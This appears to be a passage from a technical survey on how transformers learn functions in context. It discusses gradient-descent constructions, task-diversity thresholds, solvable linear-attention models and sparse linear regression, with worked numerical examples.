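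The other remedy is to add layers. Each layer can subtract from every output the part that the current weights already account for, and the next layer then takes another step using the remainder. With $\eta = 1/2$, four layers take the weights from $(2, 1.5)$ through $(1.25, 1.25)$ and $(1.375, 1.5)$ to about $(1.25, 1.56)$. The distance from the true weights falls steadily but slowly, from 1.12 to 0.50.

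These constructions show only what a transformer can represent. Akyürek and colleagues proved that an ordinary transformer, with softmax and feed-forward layers, can take one gradient step on one example using a fixed number of layers and an internal vector whose size grows in proportion to $d$. They also proved that it can update a ridge solution to include one more example if the vector's size grows with $d^2$. This update uses the Sherman–Morrison formula, which adjusts the inverse of a matrix without recomputing it from scratch. The architecture can therefore implement at least two different rules, and which one a transformer uses depends on its training.

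### What training provably finds

For a single layer of linear attention, the answer is known exactly. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, determined the best value of the layer's trainable matrix, the $\Theta$ of the previous section. With $k$ examples it is $A/k$, where $A$ multiplies each principal direction of the inputs by a number. If the inputs have variance $\lambda_j$ in direction $j$, this number is

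$$\frac{1}{\frac{k+1}{k}\lambda_j + \frac{1}{k}\sum_m \lambda_m}.$$

With many examples, the multiplier approaches $1/\lambda_j$, so the layer fully corrects for the inputs varying more in some directions than in others. With few examples, the sum in the denominator makes the steps smaller. For inputs with variances 4 and 1, the multipliers are about 0.20 and 0.63 with 10 examples, and approach 0.25 and 1 as the number of examples grows. When all directions have variance 1, every multiplier is $k/(k + d + 1)$, so the layer uses the same step size in every direction.

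For Gaussian inputs with equal variances, the normalised error of the best single gradient step is $(d+1)/(k+d+1)$. With $d = 20$ dimensions and $k = 40$ examples, that is 0.34, whereas the transformer of Garg and colleagues reached 0.0006. Their 12-layer network must therefore be doing something other than one gradient step, so the single-layer theorem is of little direct use in explaining it.

The loss is not convex, so training might not reach its global minimum. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023), Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved that gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, converges to a specific global minimum for the single layer. They also proved that the trained layer tolerates some shifts, including queries from a different distribution than the examples, but fails when the distribution of the inputs changes.

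Multiplying all inputs by 3 shows why. The outputs also triple, so each term $y_i\, x_i^\top A\, x_{\text{query}}$ in the layer's prediction grows by a factor of $3 \cdot 3 \cdot 3 = 27$, while the right answer only triples. The ratio of prediction to answer is therefore nine times what it was on the original prompt. Multiplying the regression weights by 3 leaves this ratio unchanged, because prediction and answer both triple. When Zhang, Frei and Bartlett drew the inputs of different training prompts from different distributions, the single layer still failed on new prompts, because one fixed matrix cannot suit all the distributions. Large nonlinear transformers were more robust in their experiments.

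For deeper networks the theorems are weaker. Ahn and colleagues found the best two-layer linear network only under restrictions on its weights. That network takes two gradient steps with separate step sizes for each coordinate. For more layers, they identified critical points, which are weight settings where the slope of the training loss is zero. Training could stop there, but better settings might exist. When they trained three-layer networks, the weights had the predicted structure and the loss was close to zero.

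Ott (2025), in the thesis *Context Collapse*, studied linear networks in which every layer has the same weights. With two layers and two-dimensional inputs, the best matrix only rescales the gradient when the prompt has fewer than 15 examples. With 15 or more, it also rotates the gradient, which plain gradient descent never does. So even when the layers act as gradient steps, the best rule can differ from plain gradient descent and change with the length of the prompt.

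### What trained networks do

Von Oswald and colleagues tested the gradient-step account by training a single linear-attention layer on prompts with 10 examples in 10 dimensions. On 10,000 new tasks, the layer's predictions and their sensitivity to the query closely matched those of one gradient step with the best step size. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights also matched the matrices of the construction, and a network with weights halfway between the two had the same loss as either. Agreement between weights is much stronger evidence than agreement between predictions, since different calculations can give the same answer.

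With more layers, the trained networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could describe most of the difference with one extra operation, and they named the resulting rule GD++. Before the next step, the rule replaces every input $x_j$, including the query, by

$$x_j - \gamma\, X^\top X\, x_j.$$

This shrinks the prompt's inputs most in the directions where they are most spread out. In the example with inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, the squared spread in the strongest direction is 6.9 times that in the weakest, and one application with $\gamma = 0.2$ reduces the ratio to 1.8. Gradient descent then converges faster because one step size suits all directions better. A two-layer network that used the same weights in both layers matched GD++ in both predictions and weights. A five-layer network matched its predictions once the researchers had tuned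 10 numbers, but the halfway test on the weights no longer worked, so the evidence about that network's inner calculation is weaker.

One difference between these networks and ordinary transformers is that each of their tokens holds an input and its output together, whereas the prompts of Garg and colleagues alternate between the two. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on alternating tokens, its error matched that of one gradient step instead of two. Just before the error dropped, what the first layer computed at each input began to depend on the next token, which holds the corresponding output. The first layer probably copies each output next to its input, and only the second takes the gradient step.

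The other difference is softmax attention, which turns the dot products into positive weights that add up to 1, so an example that points away from the query can no longer count negatively. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax layer with one head could not match a gradient step. Two heads can approximately match one, because one head subtracts the unwanted part of the other. Networks with softmax and layer normalisation still resembled the construction, but less closely than linear ones did.

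Akyürek and colleagues trained standard softmax transformers with up to 16 layers and compared their predictions, instead of their weights, with those of known algorithms. On noiseless prompts in 8 dimensions, the normalised squared difference between least squares and the 16-layer network that did best in validation was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. Nearest-neighbour averages and single gradient steps matched the network much less closely. When the training data contained noise, the network matched ridge regression instead, and the best-fitting penalty was the Bayes-optimal one at every noise level they tried. Garg and colleagues found that a network trained without noise followed least squares even on noisy prompts, which suggests that the penalty is stored in the weights during training and not estimated from the prompt.

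The rule also depended on depth. One-layer networks came closest to a single gradient step, though the match was not very close. Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and networks with eight or more came closest to least squares. The prompts were noiseless, so ridge regression was not optimal, and the two- to four-layer networks presumably resembled it because of their limited capacity. They may not actually be solving the ridge equations, because gradient descent that stops after a few steps shrinks the weights much as a ridge penalty does, and the comparison did not include several full gradient steps.

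To look for the calculation itself, Akyürek and colleagues trained probes, small networks that predict a quantity from the transformer's activations. In a 4-dimensional problem, the probes could recover $X^\top y$ from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12. Probes did much worse at recovering $X^\top y$ from a control network whose task had fixed weights. Finding $X^\top y$ in earlier layers than the weights fits an algorithm that works in stages, but it doesn't identify which one, because gradient descent, ridge regression and least squares all use $X^\top y$, which is the vector $(4, 3)$ in the example above. A probe's success also shows only that the information is present, and the later layers might not use it.

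### The objection from large values

Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, reject the idea that trained transformers perform linear regression at all. They say a model learns a linear function in a weak sense if its average error is low on functions like those in training, and in a stronger sense if it works out the coefficients from the examples, as linear regression does. They trained more than 30 small softmax transformers, with 1 to 18 layers, on functions $f(x) = ax + b$, and concluded that all of them learned only in the weak sense.

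Their main evidence comes from tests with larger coefficients. The networks trained on functions with $a$ and $b$ drawn from a standard Gaussian, and many had almost no error on such functions. Naim and colleagues then raised the standard deviation of the test coefficients without changing the inputs. The table gives the mean squared errors they report and the error from always answering zero.

| Standard deviation of $a$ and $b$ | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
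|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer transformer | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 73.5 |
| 18-layer transformer | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 64.6 |
| Average of three nearest examples | 0.03 | 0.27 | 1.09 | 4.01 |
| Always zero | 2.19 | 19.22 | 52.23 | 199.31 |

At a standard deviation of 10, the 12-layer network's error was 37% of the error from always predicting zero, and 18 times that of a simple average over the three nearest examples. The predictions also seemed to have upper and lower limits, which Naim and colleagues call boundary values. These were near the largest and smallest outputs seen in training, and they conjecture that the network has memorised them. Wider training distributions moved the limits outward but made the predictions somewhat less precise.

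These results conflict with those of Garg and colleagues less than they may seem to, because Garg and colleagues tested only up to three times the training scale. At that scale, the 12-layer network in the table also fails only mildly, with an error under 2% of the zero baseline. The severe failures occur at larger scales.

The objection shows that the networks do not compute exact least squares at every scale, but it also rules out many other rules. If the inputs stay the same and every output is multiplied by 10, the predictions of least squares, ridge regression, gradient descent and nearest-neighbour averages are all multiplied by 10 too, so their relative errors do not change. A network whose relative error rises from almost nothing to 37% is following none of these rules at that scale. The test therefore cannot show that gradient descent is a worse description than the other rules.

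The network's design may be enough to explain the ceiling. Transformers of the GPT-2 family apply layer normalisation just before the final read-out, which limits the length of the internal vector. The read-out is a fixed linear map, so its output is also bounded, whatever the earlier layers compute. If the networks of Naim and colleagues share this design, none of them could have passed the test at every scale. A transformer might then carry out something close to linear regression for values of familiar size and still fail on large ones. Naim and colleagues would be right that such a transformer has not learned a general algorithm, but it would still be doing more than recalling training examples.

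Theorems and weight comparisons both show that single linear-attention layers take a preconditioned gradient step. Deep softmax transformers make nearly the same predictions as least squares or ridge regression on prompts like those in training, but it is still unknown which calculation they use. Repeated gradient steps are one candidate. Naim and colleagues also mention work that proposes higher-order methods, which use the curvature of the error as well as its slope, and GD++ is already partway to such a method.

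### When to choose linear regression

Linear regression is the natural choice for studying the learning rule itself, such as how it depends on depth, noise, the type of attention or the number of training functions (discussed in a later section). It is less suitable for studying how a network uses stored knowledge. Experiments on linear regression also cannot show by themselves whether language models use gradient descent, which has to be tested on language models.

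Researchers are most likely to draw wrong conclusions from linear regression when they infer a transformer's learning rule from low error on ordinary prompts. With noiseless outputs and plenty of examples, least squares, ridge regression with a small penalty and gradient descent with many steps give almost the same predictions. Shifted prompts can distinguish these rules if the rules respond differently to the chosen shift. The table shows how four simple rules respond.

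| Change to the prompt | Least squares | Ridge, fixed penalty | One gradient step, fixed size | Average of three nearest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights tripled | prediction triples | prediction triples | prediction triples | prediction triples |
| Inputs tripled | prediction triples | roughly triples | grows 27 times | prediction triples |
| Noise added to outputs | error peaks near $k = d$ | little or no peak | no peak | no peak |
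| Query at right angles to all examples | zero | zero | zero | usually not zero |
| Query repeats one of a few examples | exact | nearly exact | usually wrong | usually wrong |

Tripling the weights cannot distinguish these rules, but repeating an example is much more informative. With only 10 examples in 20 dimensions, Garg and colleagues' transformer had an error of 0.001 on queries that repeated an example, although the best possible error on ordinary queries is 0.5. Neither a single gradient step nor an average over three neighbours would achieve an error as low as 0.001. When the query was at right angles to every example, the transformer predicted close to zero, which counts against nearest neighbours but is consistent with the other three rules.

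If a shift is so large that it pushes the outputs far beyond those in training, a failure may reflect the network's limited range instead of its learning rule. It is safer to change the directions of the inputs while keeping their typical length the same, as Garg and colleagues did in their subspace and one-orthant tests, and to test scale separately.

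## Linear regression with a limited pool of tasks

In most of the experiments so far, every training prompt used a new weight vector, so the transformer gained nothing by remembering old ones. Language models, however, train on text that covers many tasks but not every possible one, and some of those tasks recur constantly. A model trained on finitely many tasks might learn a new task from its examples, or it might only pick out the remembered tasks that fit the examples best. Experiments with the finite task pool described earlier can distinguish these possibilities.

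Before training, the experimenter draws $M$ weight vectors $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(M)}$ from a standard Gaussian. Each training prompt uses one of them, chosen at random, with new inputs and new noise. The pool size $M$ is called the task diversity.

### The pool predictor and ridge regression

The pool predictor averages the pool's vectors, and each vector counts in proportion to how probable it makes the examples:

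$$\hat w_{\text{pool}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)\top} x_j\big)^2\right).$$

The numbers $p_i$ sum to 1, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The alternative is ridge regression, derived in the previous section, with a penalty of $\sigma^2$ because the weights have variance 1.

Suppose the inputs are single numbers, the noise variance is 1, and the pool contains only the weights +1 and −1. The true weight is 0.5, which is not in the pool, and every example happens to show the input 1 with output 0.5. Each example then has a squared error of 0.25 under the weight +1 and 2.25 under −1, which multiplies the odds in favour of +1 by $e^{(2.25 - 0.25)/2} = e$. After $n$ examples, the estimates are

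$$\hat w_{\text{pool}} = \frac{e^n - 1}{e^n + 1}, \qquad \hat w_{\text{ridge}} = \frac{0.5\,n}{n + 1}.$$

| Examples | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool predictor | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.9999 | 1.0000 |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.495 |

After one example, the pool predictor is closer to the truth than ridge regression, but only because its estimate passes near 0.5 as it moves from 0 to 1. With more examples, its estimate approaches 1, which is wrong, while ridge regression approaches the true value.

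For tasks in the pool, the pool predictor is better than ridge regression. If the true weight is 1 and the first example shows the output 1, the pool predictor then estimates the weight as 0.76, while ridge regression estimates 0.5. Training prompts contain only pool tasks, so a network that follows ridge regression has a higher training loss than one that follows the pool predictor.

### The diversity threshold

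Raventós and colleagues used 8-dimensional inputs, prompts with up to 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.25. Their main network was a transformer with 8 layers and internal vectors of 128 numbers. They trained it for 500,000 steps with 256 prompts per step, or 128 million prompts in total, using pools of up to about a million tasks. They tested each network on pool tasks and on new tasks drawn from the same Gaussian. They measured the error and the average squared difference between the network's predictions and those of each reference predictor.

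With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, the network's error was very close to the pool predictor's, so it did very well on pool tasks and poorly on new ones. With larger pools, it began to do better than the pool predictor on new tasks and worse on pool tasks. With the largest pools, its error was close to that of ridge regression on both.

This change was gradual, so the error curve alone showed no obvious threshold. Raventós and colleagues found one by increasing the number of training prompts while keeping the pool the same. For pools of 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, the extra training made the network more like the pool predictor, as more repetition of the same tasks presumably should. For pools of 32,768 tasks or more, it made the network more like ridge regression, even though every additional prompt used a task from the same pool. The threshold was the same whether they doubled the number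 of prompts per step or the number of steps.

Further training therefore moves the network in a different direction above the threshold than below it. The threshold isn't the smallest pool that allows any learning of new tasks, since networks trained on much smaller pools already outperformed the pool predictor on those tasks.

The networks with large pools may simply not have trained for long enough to memorise them. To test this, Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller network, with 4 layers and a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, for up to 2 million steps. With small pools, it approached ridge regression early in training and then moved away again. The time of this turning point grew roughly as $M^{0.47}$, so quadrupling the pool roughly doubled it. With pools of more than 1,024 tasks, the network was still approaching ridge regression when training ended, though the formula predicted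 an earlier turning point. This is good evidence that the problem wasn't just too little training, but a finite run can't exclude a much later turning point. Raventós and colleagues also point out that their learning rate declined during training, which makes late changes harder to interpret.

They also considered whether the network had stored the pool's vectors imprecisely, which would make it do better on nearby new tasks than if it had stored them exactly. They imitated this by replacing each vector in the pool predictor with a narrow Gaussian centered on it, and chose the width that performed best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this predictor. It also matched ridge regression on tasks halfway between two pool tasks when the pool had 32,768 tasks, but not when it had 32 or 1,024.

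### Dimension, network size and regularisation

The threshold rose roughly in proportion to the problem's dimension, from about 16,000 tasks in 8 dimensions to 33,000 in 16 and 66,000 in 32, though three points are too few to establish a law. Raventós and colleagues lengthened the prompts and adjusted the noise to keep the problems comparable. By contrast, the pool predictor does well on new tasks only if almost any vector the Gaussian might produce is close to one in the pool, and the number of tasks this requires grows exponentially with dimension. With about a million tasks, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression in all three cases, while the pool predictor moved further from it as the dimension increased.

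Adding layers to the small network or widening its internal vectors raised its threshold, so it needed a more diverse pool, but widening the main network had no effect. A plausible reason for the increase is that a larger network can memorise more tasks. Weight decay, a form of regularisation that pulls a network's weights towards zero during training, lowered the threshold but also made performance worse, so a low threshold isn't good in itself.

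The network that Garg and colleagues trained on noiseless linear regression with only 10,000 weight vectors performed nearly as well as their unrestricted one. Even with 1,000 vectors, a network began to learn new functions. When they instead limited the number of distinct prompts, so that inputs repeated too, a network needed 100,000 prompts to begin learning new functions and 1 million to perform nearly as well as the unrestricted one.

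A pool of 10,000 is smaller than the threshold found by Raventós and colleagues, which would be about 40,000 in 20 dimensions if the trend holds. The results are compatible because Garg and colleagues measured error after a fixed amount of training. Their network could have come close to the unrestricted one even with a pool below the threshold, in which case much longer training would have shifted its predictions back towards the tasks in its pool. The experiments also differ in noise, so the comparison is only rough. Testing whether a network will keep its ability to learn new tasks requires varying the length of training as well as the pool size.

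### Whether the result is non-Bayesian

Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is Bayesian inference over the tasks in the training data, in which the model starts with a prior probability for each task and uses the prompt to update it. The pool predictor does exactly this. Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because the network's predictions differ from the pool predictor's, even though this raises its training loss, and because it solves tasks that have zero probability in the training data.

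Raventós and colleagues also drew the pool from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Networks trained on diverse pools then approached the best predictor for that distribution instead of defaulting to ridge regression, so they must have inferred something about the distribution behind the pool. The researchers suggest that some implicit regularisation in training is responsible, but they don't identify it.

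*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* offers an explanation that is Bayesian at a different level. Its prior is over the two predictors instead of the tasks, and it favours the simpler one. The pool predictor has to store every vector, which for 32,768 tasks in 8 dimensions means about 262,000 numbers, while the ridge formula is equally short for every pool. Training then supplies evidence for whichever predictor has the lower loss. After $N$ training steps, the balance between them is

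$$\log \frac{P(\text{pool predictor})}{P(\text{ridge})} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L - \Delta K.$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the pool predictor's advantage in training loss, and $\Delta K$ is its additional complexity. Because of the exponent $1-\alpha$, the evidence grows more slowly than the number of steps. The model's prediction is an average of the two predictors' outputs, weighted by these probabilities.

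Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network resembles ridge regression. With a pool of moderate size, the loss term eventually outweighs the complexity term, and the network loses its ability to learn new tasks. A larger pool delays this because there is more to store and the pool predictor's advantage in loss is smaller. The formula thus accounts for both the effect of task diversity and the turning points that Raventós and colleagues saw with small pools.

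The formula has three adjustable parameters: $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and a power that converts the length of a compressed program into a complexity penalty. After being fitted to some of the networks' outputs, it also predicted outputs at pool sizes and training times left out of the fit. For linear regression, it explained on average 97% of the variance in the predictions. It also fitted networks that predicted draws from urns or classified items. Networks with wider feed-forward layers memorised more, and their fitted complexity penalty was smaller, which is consistent with the higher thresholds of larger networks. According to the paper, Carroll and colleagues and Elmoznino and colleagues reached a similar trade-off between loss and complexity from different theoretical starting points.

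A good fit doesn't show that a network computes these probabilities or that compressed program length is the right measure of simplicity. In three of the classification settings, the measure didn't capture the network's tendency to memorise a few items, and the researchers had to multiply the complexity of the other predictor by five. They also fitted the formula only on pool tasks, although the interesting behaviour occurs on new tasks.

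*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* also rejects the factual claim that above the threshold a network only becomes more like ridge regression. In its experiments with pools of 256 and 512 tasks, the network approached both ridge regression and the pool predictor during 100,000 steps, but it approached the pool predictor faster. The paper concludes that the network would probably turn towards memorisation eventually. But its networks did move closer to ridge regression in absolute terms, which is what Raventós and colleagues measured. The pools were also far smaller than either of their thresholds, though a different network could have a lower threshold. The experiment makes a late turn plausible but does not show that it would happen with 32,768 tasks. The formula allows the time before the turn to approach infinity when the two predictors become nearly indistinguishable on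 training prompts.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "Bayesian". Both sides agree that networks trained on diverse pools don't follow the best predictor for their training distribution. This behaviour is non-Bayesian if the prior covers only the pool's tasks, but it can be approximately Bayesian if the prior includes a preference for simple predictors and training is limited. The two accounts also differ about very long training, which is more useful for predicting a model's behaviour. Under the account with the simplicity preference, the ability to learn new tasks should fade in more cases.

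### A version with an exact solution

In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) studied a single layer of linear attention to look for a theory of these results. The layer's prediction is linear in the entries of its trainable matrix $\Theta$, so training the layer is a linear regression, with about $d^2$ unknowns in $d$ dimensions and one data point per training prompt. The best $\Theta$ for a given training set therefore has an explicit formula.

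Lu and colleagues calculated the average error in the limit of large dimension $d$. Prompt length and pool size grow in proportion to $d$, because it takes about $d$ examples to estimate a weight vector and about $d$ tasks to estimate how the weight vectors are spread. The number of training prompts $n$ grows in proportion to $d^2$, the number of unknowns. Some steps of the derivation are not rigorous, but the formulas agree closely with simulations in about 100 dimensions.

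One prediction is that more training data can make the layer worse. With very long prompts, a very large pool and no regularisation, the expected squared error on new tasks is

$$1 - \tau + \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\tau} \quad \text{if } \tau < 1, \qquad \frac{\sigma^2 \tau}{\tau - 1} \quad \text{if } \tau > 1, \qquad \text{where } \tau = n/d^2.$$

With 100 dimensions and a noise variance of 0.01, scaled so that always answering zero gives an error of 1.01, the error is about 0.52 with 5,000 training prompts and 0.20 with 9,000. It rises to 1.01 with 9,900 prompts, then falls to 0.02 with 20,000. Near 10,000 prompts, the layer has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly, including the noise. Regularisation flattens this peak. Least squares shows the same kind of peak within a prompt when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions, but this one arises during training.

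The theory also has a transition in task diversity. Lu and colleagues subtract the error on pool tasks from the error on new tasks, so a gap of zero means that the layer gains nothing from having seen a task before. When the training set and the prompts are both very large, the gap is

$$\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}\,c\right) \quad \text{if } k < d, \qquad 0 \quad \text{if } k > d,$$

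where $k$ is the number of tasks in the pool and $c$ depends on how the amount of training data compares with the prompt length. In 100 dimensions with little noise, a pool of 50 tasks leaves a gap of about 0.5, and a pool of 150 leaves none. Without noise, the reason is fairly simple. Fifty weight vectors span only 50 of the 100 directions, so training provides no information about the rest, and on average half of a new weight vector lies there. Once the pool spans every direction, the layer can handle any weight vector. With finite prompts and training sets, the gap instead shrinks roughly in proportion to $d/k$.

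The pool predictor again needs exponentially many tasks to close the gap. *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention* (Letey, 2025) reports that a transformer with softmax attention and feed-forward layers also closes the gap much faster than the pool predictor.

The predicted transition is at one task per dimension, whereas Raventós and colleagues found their threshold at about 2,000 tasks per dimension. The first is defined by a gap in error and the second by the effect of further training, but the difference in architecture probably matters too. A single layer with $d^2$ adjustable numbers can store the directions in which the pool's tasks vary, but not a long list of separate tasks. A deep transformer can store such a list, so it can keep behaving like the pool predictor even when the pool's tasks span every direction. The solvable model explains why the number of tasks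 needed might grow only in proportion to the dimension, but it is a poor guide to the actual number for a deep network.

The theory also predicts that, for some pool sizes and noise levels, the error falls and then rises as prompts get longer, even on tasks in the pool. When there are too few tasks and no regularisation, the error on new tasks can grow without limit. Training and test prompts have the same length in this theory, so the result doesn't mean that adding examples to a prompt harms a trained model.

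### Pools whose tasks have something in common

So far, the tasks in a pool have been independent Gaussian vectors with no preferred direction. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* analyses the same kind of linear-attention layer when all the weight vectors lie in one low-dimensional subspace. With enough training data and a sufficiently varied pool, the main part of the layer's prediction comes from a crude estimate of the weights projected onto that subspace. The layer forms the estimate with a single gradient step, as described earlier, and the projection removes every component outside the subspace.

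Suppose the subspace is the first axis of a plane and the crude estimate is $(0.9, 0.4)$. The projection gives $(0.9, 0)$, which is an improvement if the true weights are $(1, 0)$. If they are $(1, 1)$, the projection removes the second component, which is what is new about the task, and more examples don't bring it back. Storing what tasks have in common therefore improves performance on new tasks that share this structure but harms it on those that don't. The paper tests the layer on pool tasks, new tasks inside the subspace and new tasks from anywhere in the space. This division is worth copying in other experiments, because a test that only separates old tasks from new ones can't distinguish memory for particular tasks from knowledge of their shared structure.

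The rest of the prediction is random error that depends on the training data. Part of this error is smaller when the current task resembles those in the pool. In the paper's calculations, longer prompts in both training and testing reduced the error of the two-step procedure but increased this part of the random error on new tasks within the subspace.

A subspace is an extreme case, in which some directions never occur. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* allows tasks to vary in every direction, but by different amounts in training and testing. Its formula for the error includes a mismatch term, which is large when test tasks vary mostly in directions where training tasks varied little. In one example with 120 dimensions, the training tasks vary most in the first direction and steadily less in each later one. Adding tasks to the pool lowers the error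 on test tasks with the same pattern, but can raise it on badly matched ones. This may be because the layer learns the training distribution more accurately from a larger pool, including which directions it can neglect with little effect on training error. The paper reports that its measure of mismatch also predicts the errors of nonlinear transformers.

More surprisingly, the solvable model sometimes reaches a lower test error when it is trained on a different mix of tasks from the one it is tested on, because the layer has only limited data to learn from. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a network trained on the test distribution is the best possible comparison.

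The probability of extreme tasks also matters. Azizian and Hasan prove a bound on how much worse a model does on new tasks than on its training data. In the favourable case, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of training tasks, so four times as many tasks halve it. This case allows higher confidence when extreme tasks become rare more quickly. With 1,000 tasks, it allows 95% confidence if the distribution has a finite tenth moment (the average of the tenth power of a task's size), but not if only the first five moments are finite. A thousand tasks from a heavy-tailed distribution can easily miss the rare, extreme ones that affect the average error. The theorem also covers sequences whose items depend on one another, which are closer to text than independent regression examples are.

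All three results make the number of tasks alone less informative, because two pools of the same size can prepare a model for quite different new tasks, depending on which directions the pools cover, how strongly they cover them and how often extreme cases occur.

### From a pool of vectors to a body of text

A task pool is a good model of coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible tasks the training data contains. It separates the effect of more data from that of more varied data, which would be hard to do in a language model. When the pool is smaller than the threshold, training on more prompts from it eventually makes a network worse at new tasks. Raventós and colleagues therefore suggest that language models may need greater task diversity as well as more text. They add that a moderate variety of tasks may be enough for a language model to learn many tasks quite unlike its training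 data.

The experiment gives weaker support to the second suggestion. Its "new" tasks are drawn from the same distribution as those in the pool, so they have the same form and typical size. Giving a language model an unfamiliar kind of task is more like the test outside the subspace, where knowledge from training can hurt performance.

Text also differs from a pool of tasks in ways that experiments can partly reproduce. The pool's tasks are equally frequent, whereas in text a few tasks are very common and most are rare. The section on labelled classification covers the effect of such skewed frequencies. Each regression prompt contains exactly one task, with a clear beginning and end, but a web page may contain a definition, a calculation and a translation with nothing to mark where one stops. A language model therefore also has to infer which parts of its context belong together. Regression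 in which the rule changes partway through the prompt, described earlier, adds some of this difficulty.

Text has no agreed number of tasks, and this is harder to imitate. Translation from French to English could be one task, a special case of translation, or thousands of tasks that differ in subject and style. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to sort a body of text into tasks and measure its diversity. A threshold of 16,000 or 33,000 regression vectors therefore can't be converted into a number of tasks for a language model. The direction of an effect can still carry over, such as whether greater variety helps when the amount of data stays the same, but only if a task is defined before making the comparison.

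## Sparse linear functions, decision trees and small neural networks as targets

A transformer that does well on linear regression may have learned only to fit linear functions. Garg and colleagues therefore trained a separate 12-layer transformer from scratch on each of three harder classes, again with Gaussian inputs in 20 dimensions. Sparse linear functions test whether the transformer can exploit sparsity, which least squares ignores. Decision trees test whether it can learn functions for which nobody knows a good general method. Two-layer neural networks test whether it can match a learner that normally needs thousands of training steps. The table gives the normalised errors.

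| Target | Examples | Transformer | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 3 of 20 weights nonzero | 10 | 0.09 | Lasso 0.08 |
| Decision tree, 4 levels of splits | 100 | 0.12 | greedy learning 0.80, XGBoost 0.62 |
| The same, baselines given only signs | 100 | 0.12 | greedy learning 0.50, XGBoost 0.31 |
| Two-layer network, 100 hidden units | 100 | 0.17 | network trained on the examples 0.17 |

These scores look similar, but they are evidence of very different things.

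### Sparse linear functions

To draw a sparse function, Garg and colleagues draw 20 Gaussian weights and set all but three of them, chosen at random, to zero. Least squares makes no use of this, so its error is the same as for ordinary linear functions, 0.75 after 5 examples and 0.5 after 10. Lasso, the sparse linear fit introduced earlier, looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left(y_i - w^\top x_i\right)^2 + \alpha \sum_j |w_j|.$$

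No general formula gives the Lasso solution, so a computer has to approximate it step by step, while the transformer makes its prediction in a single pass. Garg and colleagues tried five values of $\alpha$ and kept the one with the lowest error after 10 examples. The transformer came close to this tuned baseline, which is evidence that it uses sparsity.

The best possible predictor does much better than Lasso. The following argument for this is this reference's own. The outputs contain no noise, so a learner could take four examples and try each of the 1,140 possible sets of three coordinates. The right set fits all four outputs exactly. A wrong set practically never does, because it has only three adjustable weights for four equations. Four examples therefore identify the function, and the Bayes-optimal error is zero from then on. The transformer's error was still 0.58 after five examples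 and 0.09 after 10. It performs about as well as Lasso but far worse than the optimum, perhaps because 12 layers cannot search through so many sets.

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, showed how a transformer could carry out Lasso. An attention layer takes a gradient step, and the feed-forward layer after it moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. Repeating these two steps brings the weights closer to the Lasso solution. They also proved that training can find a transformer whose error above the noise level is roughly proportional to $s \log d / N$, where $s$ is the number of nonzero weights, $d$ is the total number of weights and $N$ is the number of examples. For ordinary linear regression, the corresponding quantity is $d/N$. With 3 nonzero weights, $s \log d$ is about 9 when $d$ is 20 and about 21 when $d$ is 1,000. Sparsity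 therefore helps only moderately in 20 dimensions, which makes a 20-dimensional experiment a mild test of a learner's ability to use it.

In experiments by Bai and colleagues, a 12-layer transformer with a different form of attention matched the best baseline on four of five tasks. On the fifth, sparse regression, it did better than least squares but matched Lasso only for some penalties.

*Can Custom Models Learn In-Context?* (Campbell, Lojo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 12 architectures: GPT-2, Meta's Llama, Mamba (which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention) and nine hybrids. The paper scores each model by dividing its improvement over always answering zero by the baseline's improvement, so 1 means equal to the baseline. On sparse functions, ten architectures scored between 0.91 and 0.94. One GPT-2 variant, with a different normalisation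 and a different feed-forward layer, scored 0.75. Its errors matched those of least squares, and more training did not help. Another variant was close to least squares after 100,000 steps but had moved towards Lasso by the end of training. A transformer can therefore end training with a more general rule than its training data requires. Campbell and colleagues trained each model only once, so the differences may come from the random seed rather than the architecture.

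Later work also uses sparse functions as a toy model for studying repeated sampling from a language model. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Test-Time Computing* (2025) makes every weight either 0 or 1, so that an answer is a discrete choice, like a word. It sets the transformer's negative weight estimates to zero and converts the estimates into probabilities for drawing an answer. Suppose there is one nonzero weight and the estimates are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A single draw picks the first coordinate 60% of the time, and a majority vote over many draws picks it almost always, which helps if that coordinate is right and hurts if it is wrong.

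In *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026), a transformer estimates sparse weights in 100 dimensions. The Lasso estimates pointed in almost exactly the right direction at every level of sparsity, so a learned method had little room to improve on their direction. To show an advantage over Lasso, an experimenter needs prompts short enough for Lasso to fail.

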